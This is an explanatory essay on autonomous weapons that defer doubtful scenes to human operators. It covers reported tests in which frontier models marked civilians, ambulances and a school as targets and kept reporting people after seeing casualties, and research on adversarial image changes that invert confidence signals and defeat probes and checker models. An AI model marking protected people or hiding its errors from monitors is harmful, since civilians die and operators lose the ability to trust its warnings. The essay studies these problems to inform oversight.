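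Yu and colleagues tested teams of three large open models on 952 science questions. The pooled uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.79 for the same models used alone. A simple majority vote scored 0.76, below the single-model average. In a separate test with somewhat smaller models, teams of five had almost the same AUROC as teams of two.

The method worked much less well when the models were less accurate. On questions from two other tests, where the medium-sized models each answered correctly less than half the time, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67. It still beat voting, but warnings in a weapon matter most when its models are often wrong.

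Pooling the models' answers fails when the models share a mistake. If each of three models misreads 10% of scenes and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 1 scene in 1,000. But if they all misread the same scenes, perhaps because the same shadows mislead them, all three will be wrong in 1 scene in 10, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look certain. Models that have learned from similar pictures on the internet may well share mistakes.

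One model whose answers hardly vary can cause a similar failure. As its entropy approaches zero, its weight approaches 100%, so the pooled result barely reflects the other models' disagreement. The published tests also used only multiple-choice questions, and pooling cannot add an option missing from the list.

### Frontier models that marked targets

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published in November 2026 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, described three sets of tests in which models from the leading developers did tasks they might perform in a weapon system. Vals AI's researchers found that many current models made the same troubling choice.

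In the first study, the models had to draw boxes around military targets in drone footage. Most of the frames came from a computer-generated battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armored vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets.

In the second, a model surveyed a battlefield through a drone's camera and reported whether people were visible. Each report of people led to a simulated strike, after which the model received a picture of the dead and wounded. Most models continued to report people after seeing these pictures.

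The third used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. The United States bombed the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Many of the models marked the school as a target. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 69% of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never did in the standard version of the task.

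The replies that Vals AI prints from the survey show little sign of doubt. They are short computer-readable messages stating that a person is below the drone, with no field for confidence. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the scene appeared to contain casualties, then that it would just report. Its message stated only that a person was there. The required format had no place to mention possible casualties, which an operator would want to know about. These examples do not show what confidence the models would have stated if asked.

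A model can mark few targets without reading pictures more carefully. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its drone responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. Those figures include lawful targets, so they are not error rates. GPT-6 Astra's figure rose to 92% in another version of the test, so its low figure seems to come more from reluctance to do the task than from doubt about the pictures.

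This makes disagreement within a pool of models harder to interpret. A pool that included Claude and the OpenAI models might have flagged the school because their answers differed. But if the OpenAI models held back out of reluctance, the warning would disappear once a developer trained that reluctance away for military use. A pool of only models that marked the school would have given no warning.

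Vals AI cautions that it did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful, or how they would perform in actual US military work. It also did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. EconoTimes reports that, according to Vals AI, slow responses and limited onboard computing power made general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at the time. The study is good evidence that current models will mark protected people when someone asks for targets. It cannot show how often a weapon would do so, or whether a confidence threshold would have prevented it.

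### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, had already written in February 2026 that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but wrote that they need guardrails that do not exist today. He also wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability. The statement gives a developer's view of its own products and contains no test results showing how often they fail.

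The Pentagon's public answer was mainly about who should decide. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*, report that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He also insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said no company would dictate operational decisions. "Human involvement" could mean that a person reviews every strike, or only that a commander launches the weapon, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to review a case like the man at the roadside.

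The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said on a podcast in March that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one of his examples, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which a human operator might be unable to pick out by eye. In another, a laser shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are sleeping. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases he raised, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years.

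These examples are much easier than the roadside scene. No one has to determine whether an incoming missile is civilian, and its behavior makes its purpose fairly clear. Deferring to the operator would also help little, because there is so little time and the operator may see less than the machine. The two sides' arguments are therefore compatible on missile defense. But Michael's demand for all lawful uses would also cover close ground combat, and his examples do not show that the models are reliable enough for that.

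The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut off the company's defense work. A federal appeals court let the designation stand in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that Anthropic's position is too permissive. She argues that generative models cannot handle the novel situations that arise in the fog of war. She says that if they are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for systems that recommend targets to people, who tend to trust a machine's advice. She faults Anthropic for proposing work on autonomous drone swarms for the same reason.

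Khlaaf's point about recommendations is strong, because a model that misreads a tourniquet makes the same error whether its output fires a weapon or advises a person. The person does have a chance to correct it. Her claim about novelty goes further than the evidence. The theorems on unfamiliar scenes rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that a model will fail in every new situation. Kalai and colleagues also dispute the idea, which she shares, that hallucination is inherent in such models.

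### When the enemy chooses the scenes

Confidence figures come from tests on a particular mix of scenes, but in war the enemy influences that mix. Suppose a drone makes 10 errors in 10,000 scenes that pass its confidence threshold, an error rate of 0.1%. If the enemy finds out what one of those 10 scenes looked like and stages 500 copies of it, the error rate rises to almost 5%, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

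A good decoy is designed to cause this kind of confident error. The more closely an inflatable tank resembles a real one, the fewer signs there are that a model has misidentified it. Most decoys only cause the attacker to waste a bomb. Deception is more dangerous when an enemy wants civilians to die and the weapon's owner to be blamed. Such an enemy might leave coils of wire where farmers clear their drains.

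Even without knowing how the software works, an enemy can also make the drones unsure about more scenes than their operator can check. Suppose an operator can check 30 scenes an hour and the drones normally refer 20. If the enemy has enough men crouch by roads to add 100 referrals an hour, the operator can check only a quarter of the total. Someone actually planting a bomb can then finish while the drone holds fire.

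Moving the threshold cannot solve both problems, because raising it stops more decoys but makes it easier for an enemy to flood the operators, and lowering it does the reverse.

Commanders may also respond by firing on targets they are less sure of. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Russian violations of the law of war have put great pressure on Ukrainian soldiers to respond in kind, and that Ukraine has changed its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. It warns that this makes automated drones more likely to attack civilians, wounded soldiers and friendly troops.

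### Attacks on the confidence figure

An enemy with access to the software can interfere with the warning itself. In one set of experiments, Khanmohammadi and colleagues altered images to change a model's confidence but not its answer. They searched for changes that raised confidence in wrong answers and lowered it in right ones. Each color value of a pixel could move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to see.

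The attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Across four open models and three sets of questions, the typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and 0.09 or less after it, so a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one more than nine times out of ten. This version requires knowing which answers are right. A cruder version that only lowered high confidence and raised low confidence still pushed the AUROC of the two signals tested below chance, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

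Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested the attack's effect on a system that refers doubtful answers. They set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on ordinary pictures. Under attack, the system accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. Of 100 misread scenes, the drone would normally act on 10 and refer 90, but in the worst case it would act on about 86. The attack also makes the system reject right answers, so it can cause both silent errors and needless referrals. After allowing for how often each model is normally wrong, they found that a system with the threshold could do worse than one that accepted every answer.

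The attacker in these experiments had full access to the model and could alter the digital picture after the camera took it. A fighter on the ground has neither advantage, and a pattern painted on a roof has to work from many angles and in changing light. The models were also small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. But a drone can carry only a fairly small model. Its manufacturer may start from an open model, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy whatever the manufacturer changed.

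### Defenses and their limits

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to build a more robust warning signal by training probes that read a model's internal activity, including some trained on attacked pictures. No probe was both robust and informative, because those that resisted the attack did so by losing much of the information that had made them useful. Monitoring the model's word probabilities for signs of tampering would not be enough either, since 62% of the attack's effect remained when the researchers required those probabilities to stay close to their original values.

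A separate model can check the first model's answer. This worked while the attacker had no access to the second model. It worked less well when the attacker could send the second model queries, and an attacker with full access defeated it as thoroughly as the internal signals. Keeping the checker secret therefore helps, but the enemy could capture a checker carried on a weapon over its territory. A checker on a server at the base would be safer from capture, but the weapon would need a working link to it.

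Pooling more models gives an attacker more work but does not make an attack impossible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that an earlier attack on image classifiers also defeated pools of models. Their main experiments left out methods that compare repeated answers, so they provide no figure for SCoOP. No method that Khanmohammadi and colleagues discuss guarantees that right and wrong answers stay separable under attack. Mathematical guarantees cover other properties, such as Meinke and Hein's guarantee of low confidence far from the training data.

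Different kinds of sensors are a better defense against physical decoys. An inflatable tank that fools a camera also needs a warm engine to fool a thermal sensor and metal to fool radar, and each addition costs the enemy money. The software has to be designed to compare the sensors' readings, since the models in EarthRecord seldom cross-checked their data unprompted. More sensors can also increase needless referrals, because an enemy who jams or blinds one of them can create a disagreement whenever he likes. Comparing sensors also doesn't expose a fighter who pretends to be hurt, because every sensor correctly shows a man on the ground holding his leg.

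A designer can respond to a flood of doubtful scenes by limiting how many referrals each drone sends, or by grouping similar referrals so that an operator answers them together. An enemy can exploit both measures. With a limit, the drone must decide some doubtful scenes without help, and if it always holds fire in those, the enemy can still keep it from firing. Grouping lets one real bomber hide among 50 men who are only pretending to be bombers.

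Commanders can also restrict where the weapon operates, which limits the harm a successful deception can do but does not improve the warnings. A decoy on the open ocean, far from shipping, wastes a missile, but in a village an enemy who distorts the drone's confidence can get an injured man killed.

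## What happens when the machine hands over to a person

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who has time to look, is paying attention and can judge the scene better than the drone's model did.

### When the drone cannot reach anyone

Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that electronic warfare in Ukraine blocks satellite navigation signals and cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. This makes autonomy attractive, but it also prevents the drone from referring decisions to its pilot.

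Jamming could also cut the drone off from its best model. GovAI expects the most sophisticated models to run on computers outside the drone, with smaller models on board that have narrower capabilities. Suppose a drone sends its video to a large model at the base and carries a small one as a backup. Jamming would cut off both the operator and the large model, leaving only the small one to interpret the kneeling man.

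Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use fiber-optic cables, which radio signals cannot jam. Some units have also reduced the resolution of the images their drones transmit, to make the drones harder to detect. An operator might then have to judge a scene the model was uncertain about from a worse picture than the model had.

Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses its link to the operator. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An armed drone could hold fire and either go home or keep watching until the link returns. If it keeps watching, it may still be able to ask the operator later, but it drains its battery while it waits.

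Holding fire only in doubtful scenes has two drawbacks. An enemy who knows the rule can jam the link and then operate in the kinds of scene that the drone usually refers to a person. The drone also still strikes when its confidence is high, and without the link nobody can call off a mistaken strike. Forbidding all attacks without a link would prevent such mistakes, but anyone with a good enough jammer could then disarm the drone, and the military would lose much of what it wanted from autonomy.

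### When waiting also kills

Against an incoming missile, holding fire can be the deadlier choice. Suppose a radar track is either a missile that will kill 20 soldiers or a friendly plane with a crew of two. The comparison of harms used earlier for the roadside bomber gives a threshold of

$$\frac{H}{H+B}=\frac{2}{2+20}\approx 9\%.$$

A system that minimized expected deaths would therefore fire at a track with a 10% chance of being a missile and a 90% chance of being a friendly plane.

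The system also has little time to ask a person. *Technology and Society* notes that even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react, and judging what the track is takes longer. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly. Designers therefore let some defensive systems fire unless a person stops them.

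Such exceptions need not cover a drone watching a man kneel at the roadside. The ICRC found in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons mostly attacked objects such as missiles and rockets, often at sea or around military bases, where fewer civilians are at risk. People supervised almost all of these weapons in real time. The drone also usually has alternatives to shooting the man. If a convoy is ten minutes away, the drone can warn it to stop, as long as the link works.

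### Operators for fifty drones

Suppose 50 drones each meet 20 scenes an hour and refer 36% of them, about the share left unanswered in Ortiz's video test at a threshold of 0.71. That makes 360 referrals an hour. If each took one minute, six operators would have to work without a pause. If operators needed two minutes, perhaps to request a closer pass, the work would take twelve.

Six operators would fall behind even if referrals averaged one minute each, because referrals arrive irregularly and operators cannot work ahead in quiet minutes. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that referrals arrive independently and that the time each one takes varies randomly around that average.

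| Operators | Referrals that have to wait | Average wait, all referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61% | 37 seconds |
| 8 | 36% | 11 seconds |
| 9 | 20% | 4 seconds |

Eight operators can answer 480 referrals an hour, which looks like enough for a normal day. But if smoke drifts over the district and the drones start to refer 72% of scenes, 720 referrals will arrive each hour. After half an hour, 120 will be waiting, and a new one will have to wait about 15 minutes.

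Armies may also give each operator more machines. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) expect that commanders could increasingly assign robots to individual soldiers, particularly in places too dangerous for people.

### The San Francisco power cut

The assumption that referrals arrive independently fails when one event triggers referrals from many machines at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

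In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

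The cars' perception does not seem to have been the main problem, since they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that some experts suspected a loss of cellular service had cut the cars off from remote staff. In its filing, Waymo instead attributes the delays to the number of requests.

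According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. On the evening of the power cut, an emergency dispatcher waited on hold with the company for 53 minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. Both accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

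Stopping to ask for help is cautious for one car, but it can be dangerous when hundreds do it. Some of the robotaxis blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. A group of drones could have a similar problem if several of them asked different operators about the same man and got different answers.

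Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there make fewer requests. It also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. The blackout marker is sensible because there is a known rule for dark traffic lights, but a drone has no similar rule for interpreting people in a smoke-filled village. If it referred fewer scenes to a person there, it would act on weaker evidence when conditions were most unusual.

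Steckler also warns that if Waymo's cars need help from remote operators on city streets the company has already checked, weapons will probably need more help in combat. An enemy may deliberately provoke many of the requests for help.

### The Patriot's second look

An operator who is free to take over may still not be ready to. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years on Patriot and other air defense systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

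During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

The first of these was a British Tornado jet returning to its base, which Patriot had identified as an anti-radar missile. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the American crew fired on the system's recommendation because they thought a missile was heading toward them. Both men in the Tornado died. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss to several compounding problems.

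Commanders then wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. A person therefore had to decide before every shot, which is a broader safeguard than asking a person about doubtful targets only.

Radar interference created a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment.

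A drone's operator could make the same kind of mistake. If the operator answers "keep watching", the drone might hold fire until it receives another order, or it might strike as soon as its confidence passes the threshold. The operator has to know which it will do, and what happens if nobody answers.

After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators in a deferral system may likewise lose concentration if the drones refer very few scenes, but they may fall behind if the drones refer many.

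An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He blames the Army for naively trusting the automation and poorly preparing its crews to supervise it.

The Patriot cases are weak evidence about deferral itself. The accounts do not mention any warning that the system was unsure, so they cannot show how the crews would have responded to one. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate an error rate. A similar mistake happened as recently as December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter jet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*.

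### Whether people correct the machine

A referral will probably include the model's best guess, such as "planting a bomb, 45%". That guess could sway the operator who is supposed to check it. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated drone mission with 135 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

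Participants' first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58% of their answers, and accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. They did this even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. They had also committed to an answer before hearing the robot's answer, so making operators answer first may not be enough to protect their judgment.

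Participants who changed their answers had been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. This is a problem for deferral, because a drone refers scenes when its model is uncertain, and its operator may well be unsure about many of them too. More encouragingly, participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies.

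The experiment tested memory for briefly shown symbols more than the ability to interpret a scene, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model real military targeting. Training might reduce the effect, but there is reason to doubt that it would eliminate it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

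Experience might also help people learn when to trust a machine. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes studies in which people saw the right answer after each decision and came to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Holbrook's participants received no such feedback. Drone operators often won't get any either, because it may never become clear what the man at the roadside was doing.

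One remedy is to hide the model's guess from the operator. This loses little if the guess is usually wrong in the scenes the drone hands over. In the earlier invented example, model B was right in only 4 of its 20 low-confidence scenes, so most of its guesses would have misled the operator.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to calculate how much a person working with an automated system contributes to the outcome. The contribution is often small, even when the person performs major functions. For example, if an operator sees only the drone's picture and label and accepts the label 99 times out of 100, almost every strike would have happened without the operator. The model is theoretical, leaves out time and assumes full knowledge of how the person and the machine behave. But it shows why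 a rule that only requires a person in the loop may achieve little.

### When every source agrees

Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons often compare them with an idealized soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos's account supports the objection, although he argues for keeping people in charge. In August 2009, in the mountains of Afghanistan, his intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all led him to authorize fire on the wrong location. His platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had already taken casualties.

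Sources may be less independent than they seem. A sniper who has heard that the enemy is near is more likely to take movement for an enemy, and a gunner who then looks at the same place may make the same mistake. An operator who checks a drone's referral against a patrol's report could be similarly misled, especially if the patrol had already heard what the drone had flagged.

Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A machine cannot take responsibility in this way, which is a reason to keep a person in charge even if the person makes as many mistakes as the machine. Deferral depends on a different reason, which is that the person will get more of the doubtful scenes right.

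Sometimes one person has the missing information, but someone without it makes the decision. In 1994, American fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the area. Technology and Society notes that this information never reached the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots.

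Another response is to rely less on decisions made during an attack. US Army War College Press (2026) argues that American policy should define appropriate human judgment throughout the process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Technology and Society describes choosing targets and conditions beforehand as the most meaningful form of human control over offensive weapons. Planners have more time and can consult lawyers and analysts.

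Planners can still be wrong. In 1999, American planners mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav warehouse, partly because of faulty maps, and the bombing killed three journalists. Planning ahead also works much better for a building than for a man at the roadside. Planners can forbid attacks on crouching figures in general, but they cannot know in advance what a particular person will be doing on a given evening.

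### Referring the scenes that people read better

A confidence threshold takes no account of the operator's abilities. The following invented figures show why this matters.

| Kind of scene | Scenes | Model right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 98% | 95% |
| Very dark | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar farm work | 100 | 80% | 95% |

Without referrals, the model makes 76 errors. If its confidence matches its accuracy, the 100 scenes it is least confident about are the dark ones. Referring those to the operator leaves the total at 76, because the operator can see no more in them than the model can. Referring the 100 farm scenes instead would cut the total to 61.

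Learning to defer trains a system to choose whether to handle a case itself or refer it to an expert, depending on which is likely to do better. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) dates the first such framework to 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a widely used version for tasks with several possible answers. Its ideal rule refers a case only if the model's expected error is higher than the expert's.

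The network gets one extra option, "refer", alongside its ordinary answers. Each training example needs a picture, the right answer and the answer that an expert gave. In its basic form, the loss to minimize is

$$-\ln p_{\text{right answer}}-e\,\ln p_{\text{refer}},$$

where $e$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability. The second rewards it for giving "refer" a high probability, but only on examples that the expert got right.

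Over many similar scenes, the loss is lowest when each option's probability is proportional to how often that option would have been right. For the farm scenes, the model's best answer would be right 80% of the time and "refer" 95% of the time. Their probabilities are therefore 41% and 49%, and the model refers these scenes. For ordinary scenes the figures are 98% and 95%, so the model answers them itself.

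This method could catch some confident errors that a threshold on the model's own confidence would miss. Suppose a model is 97% sure that every long rod is part of a bomb, but operators in the training data usually recognized the rods as farm tools. The network could then learn to refer scenes with rods to an operator, but it could not learn this for a tool that never appeared in the training data.

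Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, changed the training to give better calibrated estimates of whether the expert will be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) lets a system choose among several people. A drone could then send a possible tourniquet to a medic and an unfamiliar tool to someone from the district. The same paper notes that experts may do better than the best possible model because they know things that are not in its input.

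*Who Should Predict?* (2023) addresses models too limited to learn every possible rule, as a small model on a drone would be. It proposes a loss function that leads to an error-free division of work between person and model if the model can represent one. Real scenes will seldom allow an error-free division, so this guarantee is of limited use for a weapon.

The main practical obstacle is the shortage of training data. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) points out that records of human decisions are scarce and proposes ways to train with fewer of them. A military would need operators' answers to scenes whose true meaning was later established. It would have to collect those answers under realistic conditions, because the network learns how accurate the operators were when the data was collected.

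If tired operators read only 75 of the 100 farm scenes correctly, referring the scenes to them would cause 25 errors, whereas the model alone would have made 20. The network would keep referring such scenes until someone retrained it. It would also need data on how busy the operators were, since a correct answer that arrives 15 minutes late may be useless.

The basic method also assumes that either the model or the expert must answer. A weapon needs a third option, to hold fire when neither is reliable enough. If killing an innocent man is 99 times as bad as letting a bomber finish, a strike requires at least 99% confidence. An operator who is right about farm work 95% of the time is a better judge than the model, but should still not order a strike on that judgment alone.

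## How a weapon's self-assessment could be validated

### What a test has to show

A commander who relies on a weapon's warnings needs evidence that the weapon rarely makes an error without warning in the scenes most likely to confuse it. High average accuracy does not provide that evidence, because most of the test scenes may be easy.

In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull imagines a drone that circles over an area, looks for enemy armored vehicles and dives into them. In tests it recognizes 99% of armored vehicles, but it also mistakes 10% of school buses for armored vehicles. The share of its attacks that hit buses depends on how many buses it sees for every armored vehicle. If it sees 100, it attacks on average 10 buses for every 0.99 armored vehicles, so about 91% of its attacks hit buses, even though it classifies 90% of all the vehicles it sees correctly.

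Now suppose a self-check catches 90% of the mistaken identifications, refers them to a person and never refers a correct one. One bus still gets through for every 0.99 armored vehicles, so half of the attacks hit buses. If there are $x$ buses per armored vehicle and the self-check catches a share $c$ of the mistakes, the share of attacks that hit buses is

$$\frac{0.1\,x\,(1-c)}{0.99+0.1\,x\,(1-c)}.$$

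If there are 100 buses for every armored vehicle, the self-check must catch about 99.99% of the mistakes to keep mistaken attacks below one in a thousand. A real self-check would also refer some armored vehicles to a human. If it referred half of them, the drone would make fewer correct attacks, and the required catch rate would rise to 99.995%.

Catching a mistake prevents an attack only if the operator rejects the target. In this example, the operator would see about ten buses for every armored vehicle the drone attacks on its own. If the operator approved 1 in 100 of those buses, about 9% of all attacks would hit buses even if the self-check caught every mistake. A test of the software alone would miss these errors, so the trials need operators who are as busy and tired as they would be in war.

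### How many trials it takes

If a self-check misses a share $p$ of mistakes, the probability that it catches all of $n$ independent mistakes is $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of $n$ trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported series of more than 30 operations without a complication.

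To show a catch rate of 99.99%, testers would need about 30,000 misidentifications, and the self-check would have to catch all of them. Since the drone misidentifies one bus in ten, they would have to show it about 300,000 buses. If the self-check missed a single mistake, they would need about 470,000 buses.

Counting wrong attacks directly would not shorten the test, and neither would a better model, because the limit allows about one attack per 100,000 buses in either case. By the rule of three, 3,000 attacks without an error would be enough, but the drone would see about 300,000 buses while making them. A drone that mistook only 1% of buses would need a catch rate of 99.9%, which takes 3,000 mistakes to show, but it would still have to see 300,000 buses to make that many.

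The trials also have to be independent. A video of one parked bus can supply 1,000 frames, but a drone that misreads the bus in one frame will probably misread it in the others. If 30,000 mistakes come from 30 buses, they are closer to 30 trials than to 30,000. Even if the self-check catches the mistake in all 30 trials, that shows only that it misses fewer than about 10% of mistakes.

Even with enough independent trials, the limit applies only to the kinds of scene in the test. Success with clean yellow buses on American roads sets no limit for a burned-out bus, or for the white minibuses that may take children to school in another country. If testers measure each kind of scene separately, they can correct a wrong guess about how common each kind will be by recalculating for the new mix, as in the formula above for buses. But they can't recalculate for a kind of scene they never filmed.

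A simulator could easily produce 300,000 bus sightings, but the resulting limit would apply only to simulated buses. Testers would still need real buses to find out whether the drone interprets both kinds equally well. Trumbull notes that a weapon trained on synthetic data may perform differently in a new environment, and that one that keeps learning after activation may change its behavior without human input. After such a change, the test results would describe only an earlier version of the weapon.

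### Turning confidence into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a standard way to attach a guarantee to a model's confidence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, which works with any model. A drone that chooses among "hiding", "injured" and "planting a bomb" would use it as follows.

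1. Its developers collect calibration scenes that the model has not seen in training and label them correctly. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each scene they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A score near 1 means that the model was badly wrong.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and sort the $n$ scores. They take the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, which here is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
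4. For a new scene, the drone keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

If the model gives the three answers probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, the drone keeps "injured" and "planting a bomb" and refers the scene to a person because two answers remain. If the probabilities are 2%, 3% and 95%, only "planting a bomb" remains and the drone can act.

The method guarantees that

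$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model's sets will be too large or too arbitrary to be useful.

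The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration scenes and the new scene were equally likely to occur in any order. Exchangeability fails if the drone moves from a desert in summer to a town in winter, or if an enemy studies the drone and stages scenes that the drone misreads. Angelopoulos and Bates cover extensions for data that change. But the usual correction for a new mix of scenes requires an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of scene has become, which developers can only guess before a war.

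A low error rate also requires a minimum number of calibration scenes. With 500 scenes and an error rate of 0.1%, step 3 requires the 501st smallest of 500 scores. That score doesn't exist, so the drone has to keep every answer and refer every scene. It needs at least 999 calibration scenes before it can act.

### What an average guarantee can hide

The conformal guarantee limits the error rate across all scenes, but a weapon acts only when a single answer remains. A 99% guarantee for Trumbull's drone would allow about one mistake in every 101 vehicles. If there are 100 buses for every armored vehicle, that mistake could be an attack on a bus, so half of the drone's attacks could hit buses without breaking the guarantee.

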